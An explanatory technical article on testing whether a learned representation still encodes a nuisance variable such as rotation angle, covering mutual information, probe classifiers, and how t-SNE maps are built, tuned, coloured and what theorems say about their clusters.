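# Using t-SNE plots and probe accuracy to check whether a learned representation still encodes a nuisance variable

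## What it means for a representation to keep or discard a nuisance variable

An encoder is the part of a trained model that turns an input, such as an image, into a vector of numbers called the input's representation. The rest of the model uses only this representation to predict the target, such as which digit an image shows or whose face is in it. A nuisance variable is a factor that changes the input but carries no information about the target, such as the lighting in photographs of the same person or the angle of the page in scans of the same 7. Many training methods aim to produce encoders that discard nuisance variables.

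Researchers commonly use two checks to find out whether an encoder has kept or discarded a nuisance variable. One is to draw a t-SNE map, a two-dimensional scatter plot of the representations, colour each point by its nuisance value and look for clusters of one colour. The other is to train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the nuisance variable from the representation, and see whether it does better than guessing.

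For example, in *Unified Adversarial Invariance*, Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues (2019) rotated images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset by 0, ±22.5 and ±45 degrees. The digit is the target and the angle is the nuisance variable. Every image appears at all five angles, so each angle makes up a fifth of the data and knowing the angle doesn't help predict the digit. They trained models on these five angles and also tested them at unseen angles of ±55 and ±65 degrees.

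The most common reason for removing the angle is to help the classifier work at angles it wasn't trained on, like those extra test angles. A model trained on five angles can learn five versions of each digit, which works at those angles but may fail at a sixth. Jaiswal and colleagues call this robustness by inclusion. They argue for exclusion instead, because the classifier cannot tie a digit to particular angles if the representation holds no information about the angle. This is a reason to expect better performance at new angles, but not a guarantee, because an encoder that discards the angle within the training range may not discard it at 65 degrees.

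Fairness and privacy are other reasons to discard a nuisance variable. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) treats them in the same mathematical framework as rotation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives two cases: an organisation that screens résumés and does not want gender to affect the outcome, and a data distributor that sells representations but wants to hide the race or gender of the people they describe.

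### Independence and mutual information

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines nuisance and invariance through statistical independence. A nuisance for a task is any random variable that affects the data and is independent of the target. A representation is invariant to the nuisance if it is independent of the nuisance. For the digits, this means that the representations have the same distribution at every angle. Even with unlimited data, no one could distinguish the set of vectors for all upright digits from the set for all digits turned by 45 degrees.

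An equivalent condition is that the mutual information between representation and nuisance is zero. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For a representation Z and a nuisance N it is

I(Z;N) = Σ p(z,n) log₂ [ p(z,n) / (p(z) p(n)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Each term compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables were independent. Take a reduced case with only two angles, equally common, and an encoder whose whole output is one of two codes, A or B. The table gives the share of images that fall in each cell for three such encoders.

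| Encoder | 0°, code A | 0°, code B | 45°, code A | 45°, code B | Mutual information | Best possible accuracy at guessing the angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards the angle | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 bits | 50% |
| Keeps part of it | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.28 bits | 80% |
| Keeps all of it | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 bit | 100% |

The middle figure can be read as an improvement in prediction. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) explains that mutual information is the drop in expected log loss when the best possible classifier gains access to the representation. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the right answer. Without the representation, the best forecast is 50–50, and the average log loss is 1 bit per image. With it, the best forecast is 80–20, and the average log loss falls by 0.28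 bits to 0.72. With five equally common angles, a representation can hold at most log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits about the angle.

An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image meets the definition perfectly and is useless, so in practice the aim is to discard the nuisance while keeping the target. Achille and Soatto prove a bound that connects the two. If a representation keeps everything the image reveals about the target, then

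I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y),

where X is the image and Y the target. Ten equally common digits amount to 3.32 bits. A representation that identifies the digit and holds 4 bits about the image in total therefore has at most 0.68 bits left over for the angle, and one that holds exactly 3.32 bits has none. The difficulty lies in measuring I(Z;X), since mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions.

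### Four different claims

Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, trained a two-layer network to predict the angle of the rotated digits from their encoder's output. It reached an accuracy of 0.20, the rate of blind guessing among five angles, and they wrote that this "indicates perfect invariance to rotation angle". That sentence moves from what one network could predict to a property of the representation itself. At least four claims are in play when people say that a representation "contains" a nuisance:

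1. Presence: the representation and the angle are statistically dependent, so their mutual information is above zero.
2. Recoverability: a particular kind of reader, such as a linear classifier or a two-layer network, can predict the angle from the representation better than by guessing.
3. Use: the model's own prediction of the digit depends on what the representation holds about the angle.
4. Movement: the representation of a given image changes when someone rotates that image.

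Presence and recoverability differ because mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, yet nobody who lacks the means to decrypt them can learn anything from them. Their remedy is to replace "the best possible classifier" with "the best classifier in a chosen family", written V:

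I_V(Z→N) = H_V(N) − H_V(N|Z).

The first H is the lowest expected log loss that the family V can reach without the representation, and the second is the lowest it can reach with it. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. If the representation and the nuisance are independent, it gives zero for every family. But a zero for one family doesn't mean that other families can't extract information about the nuisance. Xu and colleagues found this on three datasets common in fairness research. Representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute from one class of neural networks hid it quite well from that class, but leaked it to other classes.

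An encoder can keep a nuisance variable in a form that a probe can recover, even when the variable is useless for the encoder's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences. For the simplest encoder, its accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 82.4% for the same encoder trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses, and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started from. With random starting vectors, it fell to about 61%, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the training strings, and a probe could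 detect that as well.

How well a probe reads a variable may not match how much the model uses it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects in an image, using a vector for each image patch that it updates at every layer. They trained linear probes to read the count from these vectors. Separately, they copied vectors from the model's run on one image into its run on another to see whether its answer changed. In the last layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but swapping the vectors flipped the answer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that linear probes could read many task variables from a model that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles, but deleting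 the directions the probes had found often did about as little damage as deleting random ones.

Which claim matters depends on why someone wants to remove the nuisance variable. A data distributor needs to know whether the attribute is present in the representation, or at least whether any decoder a customer might build could recover it, even if the original model never used it. If the goal is good accuracy at an angle of 65 degrees, a trace of the angle that the model doesn't use may be harmless.

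### A representation that moves without revealing the angle

For rotations, Achille and Soatto treat a representation that carries no information about the nuisance as equivalent to one that doesn't change with it. They write that a deterministic encoder f is invariant to such a nuisance if and only if f(g·x) = f(x) for every image x and every rotation g. One direction holds for the rotated digits: each image appears at every angle, so an encoder whose output never changes under rotation cannot carry information about the angle. The other direction fails, because a toy encoder shows that the output can change under rotation without carrying information about the angle.

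Suppose we sort the images of each digit by stroke thickness into five equal groups, numbered 0 to 4. Rotation does not change thickness, so a rotated image stays in its group. We also number the five rotation angles 0 to 4, from −45 to 45 degrees. The encoder outputs the correct digit and a second number, which is the remainder when the sum of the group number and the angle number is divided by five. The table shows this second number.

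| Thickness group | −45° | −22.5° | 0° | 22.5° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each row follows one image as it rotates, and its code changes at every step. Each column pools all images at one angle and contains each code exactly once. The pooled codes therefore have the same distribution at all five angles, so the code has zero mutual information with the angle, and no probe can predict the angle with better than 20% accuracy. t-SNE plots and probe accuracy both use only pooled codes and their angle labels, so neither can detect that each image's code changes as it rotates. Detecting this requires encoding the same image at two angles and comparing the codes. Anyone who also knows the stroke thickness from another source can subtract it from the code and recover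 the angle exactly.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a two-valued version of this construction and prove more generally that no set of independence conditions limits how often an output would have stayed the same for the same case if one variable had taken a different value. If a code has two values, each given to half the images at each of two angles, the share of images whose code stays the same under rotation can be anything from none to all. A trained network is unlikely to arrive at remainders modulo five by accident. But independence in the pooled data is no evidence that each image's representation stays the same under rotation, and the equivalence that Achille and Soatto state holds only if we require independence for each image separately.

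### Nuisance variables and correlated attributes

The experimenters made the angle of a digit independent of which digit it is, but many attributes that people want to remove are not independent of the target. Jaiswal and colleagues also use an income dataset of 45,222 people, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and the unwanted attribute is age. Because age correlates with the target, they call it a biasing factor and reserve "nuisance" for variables like the angle. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), however, applies "nuisance" to variables that do correlate with the label.

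The difference matters because full removal of a correlated attribute has a price. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, note that independence from such an attribute necessarily makes the target harder to predict, and Zhao and colleagues calculate by how much. Suppose the target Y and the attribute A each take two values and the input determines both. Then the most a representation can hold about the target, while staying independent of the attribute, is

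H(Y) − Δ · H(A),

where H is the uncertainty in a variable, in bits, and Δ is the difference between the two groups in how often the target is positive. As an invented case, let half the people be young and half old, with 20% of the young and 60% of the old above the threshold. Then H(Y) is 0.97 bits, H(A) is 1 bit and Δ is 0.4, so removing age completely costs 0.4 of the 0.97 bits. For the rotated digits the digit frequencies are the same at every angle, and removal costs nothing.

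In the invented case, the target gives some information about age. Someone who knows only whether a person is above the threshold, and guesses "old" if so and "young" if not, is right 70% of the time instead of 50%. Any representation that predicts the target perfectly must therefore allow age to be predicted with at least 70% accuracy, and a probe that reaches 70% may be using only information about the target. In the rotated digits, the digit gives no information about the angle, so a probe that reliably beats the chance accuracy of 20% is using other information in the representation.

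## How a t-SNE map is made and read as a test

t-SNE, or t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, is a method for drawing vectors with many dimensions as points in a plane. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it partly with images of objects from several viewpoints in mind. Vectors that are close neighbours should end up as close neighbours on the map, while the exact size of large distances matters little.

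t-SNE doesn't use the angle labels, which only set the colours of the points on the finished map. If points of one colour end up together, either the distances between the representations depend on the angle or the grouping is an artefact of the method. Telling which is the case takes some knowledge of how t-SNE turns distances into positions.

### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Let z_i be the representation of image i. t-SNE first converts the distances from z_i to all other representations into probabilities. It centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width σ_i on z_i and assigns every other point j a share in proportion to the height of the curve at its distance:

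p(j|i) = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖z_i − z_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

A width that suits a crowded region is too narrow for a sparse one, so each point has its own. The user sets a single number for all points, the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the σ_i that produces it:

perplexity = 2^H_i, where H_i = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

H_i is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. A point with k equally likely neighbours has a perplexity of k, so perplexity works as a soft count of neighbours.

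Suppose an encoder kept the angle, and its representation of an upright 7 lies at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from those of four other images. If the user asks for a perplexity of 2, a width of 1 is too small, giving 1.73, and a width of 2 is too large, giving 3.34. The search keeps halving the interval between these widths and stops at about 1.14. The table shows the resulting probabilities and those for a perplexity of 3.

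| Neighbour of the upright 7 | Distance | Probability at perplexity 2 (σ = 1.14) | Probability at perplexity 3 (σ = 1.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another upright 7 | 1 | 0.733 | 0.518 |
| A 7 turned by 22.5° | 2 | 0.231 | 0.310 |
| A 7 turned by 45° | 3 | 0.034 | 0.132 |
| An upright 1 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.040 |

At perplexity 2, the other upright 7 has nearly three quarters of the probability. At perplexity 3 it has about half, and most of the probability it lost has gone to the turned 7s. So perplexity affects how strongly a difference in angle can shape the map, even though the representations are the same in both columns.

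The separate widths also tend to even out the sizes of clusters on the map. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they came out about the same size. The size of a coloured patch therefore doesn't indicate how much the representations at that angle vary.

Many people reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions before this first step. Van der Maaten and Hinton cut their data to 30 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can change the result, especially if it discards a large part of the variance. If the encoder stores the angle in the discarded directions, the map won't show it, however the points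 are coloured.

### From probabilities to positions

The probabilities so far are lopsided, because p(j|i) and p(i|j) use different widths. t-SNE averages them into one similarity for each pair, where n is the number of points:

p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

Suppose the five images in the example are the whole dataset, and the probability from the other upright 7 to the first is 0.60. Their similarity is then (0.733 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.133. Averaging also ensures that an outlier's position on the map matters. If all points shared one width instead, an outlier would have tiny similarities to every other point, so its position would barely affect the quantity t-SNE minimizes. With averaging, each point's similarities add up to more than 1/(2n), where n is the number of points.

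On the map, where m_i is the position of image i, the similarity of two points is

q_ij = (1 + ‖m_i − m_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖m_k − m_l‖²)⁻¹.

This curve is a Student t-distribution, the "t" in t-SNE. It falls off much more slowly than the Gaussian used in t-SNE's predecessor, SNE. At a map distance of 3, the t-distribution is still at a tenth of its peak, while the Gaussian has dropped to about a ten-thousandth. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the slower curve because a plane has too little room to preserve the distances between points in many dimensions. For example, eleven points can be equidistant in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. With a Gaussian on the map, the weak attractions between many moderately distant points add up and crush the map towards its centre. The Student t-distribution lets these points sit much further apart, which opens gaps between clusters.

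t-SNE then looks for positions that make the map similarities match the original ones. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

The loss penalises placing close neighbours far apart more than placing distant points close together. With natural logarithms, a pair with p = 0.10 and q = 0.01, close in the representation but far apart on the map, adds 0.23 to the loss. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.10 contributes −0.02. It raises the loss only indirectly, because the q values add up to 1 and a larger q for this pair leaves less for others. t-SNE therefore mainly preserves close neighbours.

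To lower the loss, the algorithm starts from a small random cloud of points and moves each one in small steps against the gradient

∂C/∂m_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(m_i − m_j)(1 + ‖m_i − m_j‖²)⁻¹.

Each term acts like a spring between two points. Suppose the two upright 7s are 1 apart on the map, and the unnormalised weights of all 20 ordered pairs add up to 5. Then q = 0.5/5 = 0.10, which is below its target of 0.133, so the spring pulls them together with a force of 4 × 0.033 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.07. If they were 0.5 apart and the total were still 5, q would be 0.16 and the spring would push them apart.

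Van der Maaten and Hinton took 1,000 such steps. For the first 50, they multiplied every p_ij by 4, which they call early exaggeration. The q values must add up to 1, so they can't all rise to match, and the steps concentrate on the largest similarities. This creates tight clusters with empty space around them, so whole clusters can move past one another into a better arrangement.

### The shapes a retained angle can take

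The most obvious sign of a retained angle is one cluster per angle, which appears when the angle affects the distances more than anything else. Jindal and Manduchi (2022), in *Contrastive Representation Learning for Gaze Estimation*, trained an encoder on photographs of faces without gaze labels and drew a t-SNE map of its output. Images with roughly the same gaze direction formed clusters, even when they showed different people. They wanted the encoder to keep gaze direction, but a nuisance angle that dominated the distances would produce the same kind of clusters.

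If the target affects the representation more than the angle does, the angle may appear only as splits within the target's clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped ten photographs of each of 40 people. Some people's photographs formed two clusters, usually because the head faced a significantly different way in some of them, or because the expression differed or the person wore glasses. The split alone doesn't identify the cause, but if the data include head direction, colouring the points by it would show whether it explains the split.

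An angle can also vary smoothly across a cluster without splitting it. In the same paper's map of 6,000 ordinary MNIST digits, the main variation within the clusters of ones, fours, sevens and nines included the slant of the handwriting. Someone who looks only for separate patches of one colour will miss this gradual change.

If the rotation covers a full circle, the angle can form a closed loop in the t-SNE map. Van der Maaten and Hinton show this with COIL-20, a set of 1,440 images of 20 objects. Each object appears at 72 orientations, 5 degrees apart, so the last view is also 5 degrees from the first. For many of the objects, the map shows a ring of 72 points. They applied t-SNE to pixels (after PCA), so the rings show how an angle appears when no encoder has been trained to discard it. Jaiswal and colleagues rotated their digits by only −45 to 45 degrees, so a retained angle would appear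 as an open strip or separate groups rather than a ring.

Some COIL-20 objects did not give clean rings. Where an object looks similar from the front and the back, the map bends the ring, bringing the two views close together. On a map coloured by angle, the colours for 0 and 180 degrees would then mix, although the representation still distinguishes both from 90 degrees. The four toy cars formed four long parallel shapes, aligned so that different cars at the same orientation lay side by side. Position in this part of the map reflects both orientation and identity, and t-SNE could not keep the four cars clearly apart.

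### How t-SNE can tear a loop

A ring on the map is good evidence that the angle follows a circle in the representation, but a missing ring is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Wattenberg and colleagues placed points along a trefoil knot, a closed curve in three dimensions, and ran t-SNE five times at perplexity 2 and five times at perplexity 50. At perplexity 2, two runs produced a circle and the other three broke the curve, each in a different way. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same picture apart from rotation and reflection.

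Counting neighbouring pairs helps to explain the difference. Suppose that in a ring of 72 views, the k nearest views on each side of every view count equally as its neighbours. Cutting the ring in one place separates k(k + 1)/2 of the 72k neighbouring pairs. For k = 1 that is 1 pair in 72, or 1.4%, and for k = 20 it is 210 in 1,440, or 15%. A tear therefore adds little to the loss at low perplexity. If the random start leaves the two ends on opposite sides of the map, only a few neighbouring pairs pull them together, and repulsion from the points in between can keep them apart. Because the algorithm only takes steps that reduce the loss, it can settle in a torn layout even though a whole ring would have a lower loss.

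t-SNE can also tear apart a range of angles that doesn't form a circle. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from primate brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, with ages from 0 to 120 days. Age varies continuously in these data, and two other methods, PHATE and Laplacian eigenmaps, showed it as a trajectory, but t-SNE broke it into separate clusters. This error is fairly harmless when checking for a nuisance variable, because a torn ring or strip still has its colours grouped. However, five clusters on a map don't prove that the encoder stores the angle as five separate categories. To test whether a ring is real, de Bodt and colleagues recommend applying persistent homology, a technique that detects holes in clouds of points, to the original vectors.

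### Settings that change the picture

Van der Maaten and Hinton used a perplexity of 40 and wrote that values between 5 and 50 are typical. Wattenberg and colleagues tried values from 2 to 100 on simple data and found that the choice needs more care. With 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions, a perplexity of 2 produced what looked like dramatic clusters. They also advise keeping the perplexity below the number of points, because software can behave unpredictably otherwise. Their main advice, to look at several perplexities, still stands. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend varying the perplexity, while leaving the optimisation settings at their defaults in most cases.

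Rotated copies of the same images create a further problem at low perplexity. If an encoder removed the angle completely, the five copies of an image would have identical representations, and each copy's four nearest neighbours would be the other four. At a perplexity of about 4, a map of all the copies would break up into tiny clumps, one per image, each containing all five colours, and would show very little about how different images relate. At a very high perplexity, each point has hundreds of neighbours, and a slight effect of the angle on the nearest ones can be lost among the rest. Grouping by colour that persists over a range of perplexities is better evidence than grouping that appears at a single value.

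The random seed matters because the loss has many local minima, and the map depends on where the points start. When the map serves as a test, choosing among runs can bias the result, because a researcher who hopes the angle is gone may keep the map with the best-mixed colours. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw no great harm in running t-SNE several times and keeping the best map, but their purpose was to see structure in the data at hand. They also found that the quality of their maps varied little from run to run. Modern software often starts from an informative layout computed from the data, which de Bodt and colleagues say helps. This makes runs more alike, but they can still all contain the same distortion.

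Stopping a run too soon causes a different error. In the 2016 guide, two plain clusters looked like lines or single points when the run stopped after 10 to 120 steps, so pinched shapes in a map may mean that it needed more steps. The guide uses 5,000 steps for most of its examples but says that no fixed number works for all data.

The effect of a given perplexity depends on the number of points. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another. With 50 points in each cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed the distances well, but with 200 points in each, none of the perplexities they tried worked. They conclude that distances between well-separated clusters may mean nothing, so the gap between two angles on a map doesn't measure how strongly the encoder separates them. Comparisons between papers need the same caution, because a perplexity of 40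 covers about 0.7% of a sample of 6,000 images but less than 0.1% of 60,000. The original algorithm was too slow for much more than 10,000 points, so people had to take samples, but current versions can handle tens of millions.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that barely clustered data can produce a cleanly clustered map, so some doubt about clusters remains even when the settings are chosen carefully. De Bodt and colleagues advise against basing any definitive claim about the data on a two-dimensional map, and recommend testing whatever it suggests by other means. For the angle, one simple test is to count how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours in the representation space share its angle, leaving out copies of the image itself. With five equally common angles, about a fifth should match if the angle has no influence on which images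 are neighbours.

### Drawing and colouring the map

Some errors arise only when the map is plotted. In a crowded plot, later points cover earlier ones. A rotated dataset often lists all the images at −45 degrees, then all those at −22.5 degrees and so on, and plotting software usually draws the rows in order. Even if the angles are thoroughly mixed in the map, the reader sees mostly the colour drawn last. A larger group drawn later can also hide a small one. De Bodt and colleagues suggest smaller, more transparent points and a random drawing order. Drawing each angle in its own panel, with the points in the same positions, also solves the problem.

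The choice of colours can hide a gradient. Five unrelated colours, such as red, green, blue, orange and purple, make 22.5 and 45 degrees look as different as −45 and 45. With 72 orientations, the reader can't tell the colours apart, and a smooth change looks random. For continuous variables, de Bodt and colleagues recommend a continuous colour map in which equal steps in the variable look like equal steps in colour. If the values have a meaningful midpoint, such as upright for the digits, they recommend a scale that changes from a central colour to a different colour on each side. Angles that cover a full circle need a scale that ends on the colour it began with, or 355 and 0 degrees will look like opposites.

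Colour can also mark which points come from the same source. Jindal and Manduchi had photographs of each person from four cameras at once, and on a second map they gave the four views from one moment the same border colour. The views landed close together, which they took as showing invariance to viewpoint. Unlike colouring by viewpoint, this method can show whether the representation of a scene moves with the nuisance. The digits could be coloured this way too, with one colour for the five copies of each image. However, before drawing this map, Jindal and Manduchi had multiplied each representation by a matrix that corrects for the known position of its camera, so the map doesn't establish that the encoder's own output is invariant. Even views that lie close together can also differ by a small, consistent amount that identifies the camera.

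The most misleading choice is to colour the map only by the target. In *ShapeEmbed*, Foix Romero, Russell and colleagues (2025) describe a method for representing the outlines of objects regardless of position, size and orientation. They trained it on randomly rotated and shifted MNIST digits and compared it with a standard variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. They then drew a t-SNE map of each representation at perplexity 5, colouring the points by digit. The autoencoder's map had no visible structure, while the ShapeEmbed map had clusters that matched the digits. In the caption, they describe the ShapeEmbed representation as one that "ignores orientation and position".

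The map can't support that description, because none of its colours represent orientation. Orientation could still vary smoothly across each of the ten clean digit clusters, as slant does across the ones in van der Maaten and Hinton's map. The figure and the classification scores do support the claim that the digits are easier to tell apart. A simple classifier's F1-score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 0.85 on the ShapeEmbed representations and 0.38 on the autoencoder's.

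ShapeEmbed's input is a separate reason to expect it to discard most of the angle. The input is a table of distances between points along the outline, and rotating a shape leaves those distances unchanged. But the table also depends on where along the outline the list of points begins, and this can change as the digit turns, for example if the software that traces the outline starts at the top of the image. Foix Romero and colleagues built the encoder to ignore the starting point, but they acknowledge that parts of its architecture make this only approximate, so some information about the angle could get through. They rotated the digits themselves, so they could also have coloured both maps by angle. If similar angles had grouped together on the autoencoder's map but were mixed on ShapeEmbed's, that would have been evidence, though not proof, that ShapeEmbed had removed the angle.

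## What theorems and simulations show about clusters in t-SNE maps

t-SNE provably separates a representation's compact clusters on the map if they are far enough apart in the representation. But someone checking for a nuisance variable has to infer the structure of the data from the map, which these proofs don't cover. Later theorems and simulations address that inference and give much less reason to trust it.

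### When clusters in the data reach the map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied the early exaggeration phase, writing α for the factor that multiplies the similarities p_ij. They make three assumptions:

1. Any two points in the same cluster have a similarity of at least 1/(10·n·m), where n is the number of points and m the size of the cluster. If every point shared its probability equally among its own cluster, each similarity would be about 1/(n·m), so every pair needs at least a tenth of an equal share.
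2. The factor α and the step size h suit the number of points. For example, α = n/10 and h = 1 will do.
3. The points start inside a small square, 0.02 units wide.

Each cluster on the map then shrinks exponentially fast until its diameter is at most

c · h · (α · S + 1/n),

where S is a point's total similarity to other clusters and c is a constant. The better the clusters are separated in the data, the smaller S is and the tighter they become on the map.

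Two clusters could shrink onto the same spot, so shrinking alone doesn't prove that t-SNE separates them. Linderman and Steinerberger thought this overlap extremely unlikely but did not rule it out. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) ruled it out in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* by tracking the centre of each cluster. A random start leaves the centres slightly apart, and they move too slowly during early exaggeration to meet. By the end of this phase, each point is at least twice as far from any point in another cluster as from any point in its own.

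The proof requires clusters that are roughly spherical and well separated. Each cluster has a typical squared distance b. Any two members must be at least b/(1 + γ) apart in squared distance, and each member must have at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b. The squared distance between points in different clusters must be at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of the two b values, where n is the number of data points. A smaller γ means that distances within a cluster must be more uniform, but clusters can be closer together.

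Arora and colleagues show that t-SNE separates round Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in each of d dimensions if their centres are about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. In 10,000 dimensions, the clouds have a radius of about 100, but their centres can be only about 10 apart. The average squared distance between points is then 20,000 within a cloud and 20,100 between clouds, a difference of half a percent. So even this positive theorem implies that a wide gap on the map can come from a very small difference in distance.

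These guarantees only partly cover t-SNE as people use it. With k clusters, Arora and colleagues need α to be well above k²√n log n and well below n, whereas standard software uses 12. Their guarantees also stop at the end of early exaggeration, while a normal run continues for hundreds of steps. In the experiments in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026), the map at that point differed significantly from the final one, so later steps might undo the separation. Linderman and Steinerberger say their result applies to the standard settings, α = 12 and h = 200, up to about 20,000 points. However, their limit on cluster diameter grows with the step size h and includes a constant c. They estimate c at about 10 but think that is too high. With c = 1 and 10,000 perfectly separated points, the limit is 200/10,000 = 0.02, which is the width of the starting square, so the theorem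 doesn't guarantee any shrinking.

Real data often fail the conditions as well. *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) reports tests of them on several datasets, including COIL-20, the photographs of rotating objects. At the default perplexity of 30, 23% of same-cluster pairs in COIL-20 had a similarity below Linderman and Steinerberger's minimum, as did 48% in a set of handwritten digits. None of the datasets met Arora and colleagues' separation condition for any γ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. A typical cause is a cluster that follows a curve, such as the ring formed by views of one object. Points far apart on the curve belong to the same cluster but have almost no similarity.

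These results don't cover data that fail the conditions, and a map of such data may still show clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger do offer a limited converse. If the data are clustered and α is large, the data have at least as many clusters as the map has separate groups. But this assumes that the data are clustered, which is what a reader of the map is trying to find out.

### The same map from strongly and barely separated data

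Bergam and colleagues show that the strength of the separation can't be read off the map at all. Their main tool is a simple property of the neighbour probabilities, which Lee and Verleysen had also studied. Add the same constant C to every squared distance d_ij² between two representations. Then

exp(−(d_ij² + C) / 2σ_i²) = exp(−C / 2σ_i²) · exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²),

new p(j|i) = [exp(−C / 2σ_i²) · exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²)] / [exp(−C / 2σ_i²) · Σ_{k≠i} exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)] = old p(j|i).

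Because the factor containing C cancels at every width σ_i, the search for the right perplexity ends at the same width. The rest of the algorithm uses only these probabilities, so it produces the same map from the same starting positions.

In the earlier example, the upright 7 has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 31.64, 31.69, 31.76 and 31.87. The farthest neighbour was four times as far away as the nearest, but is now less than 1% farther away than the nearest. At perplexity 2, t-SNE still gives the nearest neighbour a probability of 0.733 and the farthest 0.002.

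Points with these new distances always exist, although they may need many more dimensions. One way to construct them is to give each point its own extra axis and move it √(C/2) along that axis. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) on each of two new axes, which adds exactly C to their squared distance. Independent noise in many dimensions has nearly the same effect. Bergam and colleagues drew samples from two Gaussians in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension grew, the distances became more alike, but the map looked much the same. They note that this can be useful because it lets t-SNE filter out noise.

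Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change the map either, because the widths grow or shrink in proportion. In *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, Verma combines the two steps by taking three points with squared distances of 5, 10 and 10, adding 10,000 to each distance and dividing by 10,000. The results are 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010, so the points are now almost equally far apart, but their t-SNE map is unchanged.

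To measure separation, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. A score near 1 means tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means hardly any separation. If all distances are 1 within clusters and 2 between them, the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes them √101 and √104, or 10.05 and 10.20, and the score drops to 0.015.

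Their Theorem 3 generalises this to any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original, yet which has exactly the same stationary maps at every perplexity. Stationary maps are layouts where the gradient is zero, so the algorithm can stop there. Corollary 4 gives an extreme case with two clusters of equal size, in which a single map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 minimises the loss for datasets whose own scores cover every value between 0 and 1.

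Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor for real data, a standard set of 2,638 blood cells described by 50 numbers each. They shrank the squared distances between cells until the largest was a small number ε, added 1 to all of them, and computed points with those distances. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets are practically indistinguishable, but the clusters in the impostor data are far less distinct when measured by distance. Running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact invariance, but in a test with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, they still found datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores after PCA.

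The impostor dataset's clusters are weak but real. Adding a constant to the distances preserves their order, so every cell keeps the same nearest neighbours. If each cluster held a single rotation angle, a nearest-neighbour classifier would predict the angle equally well from either dataset. The theorem is therefore about how far apart the groups are, and it doesn't give an example of a map that shows an angle the data don't contain.

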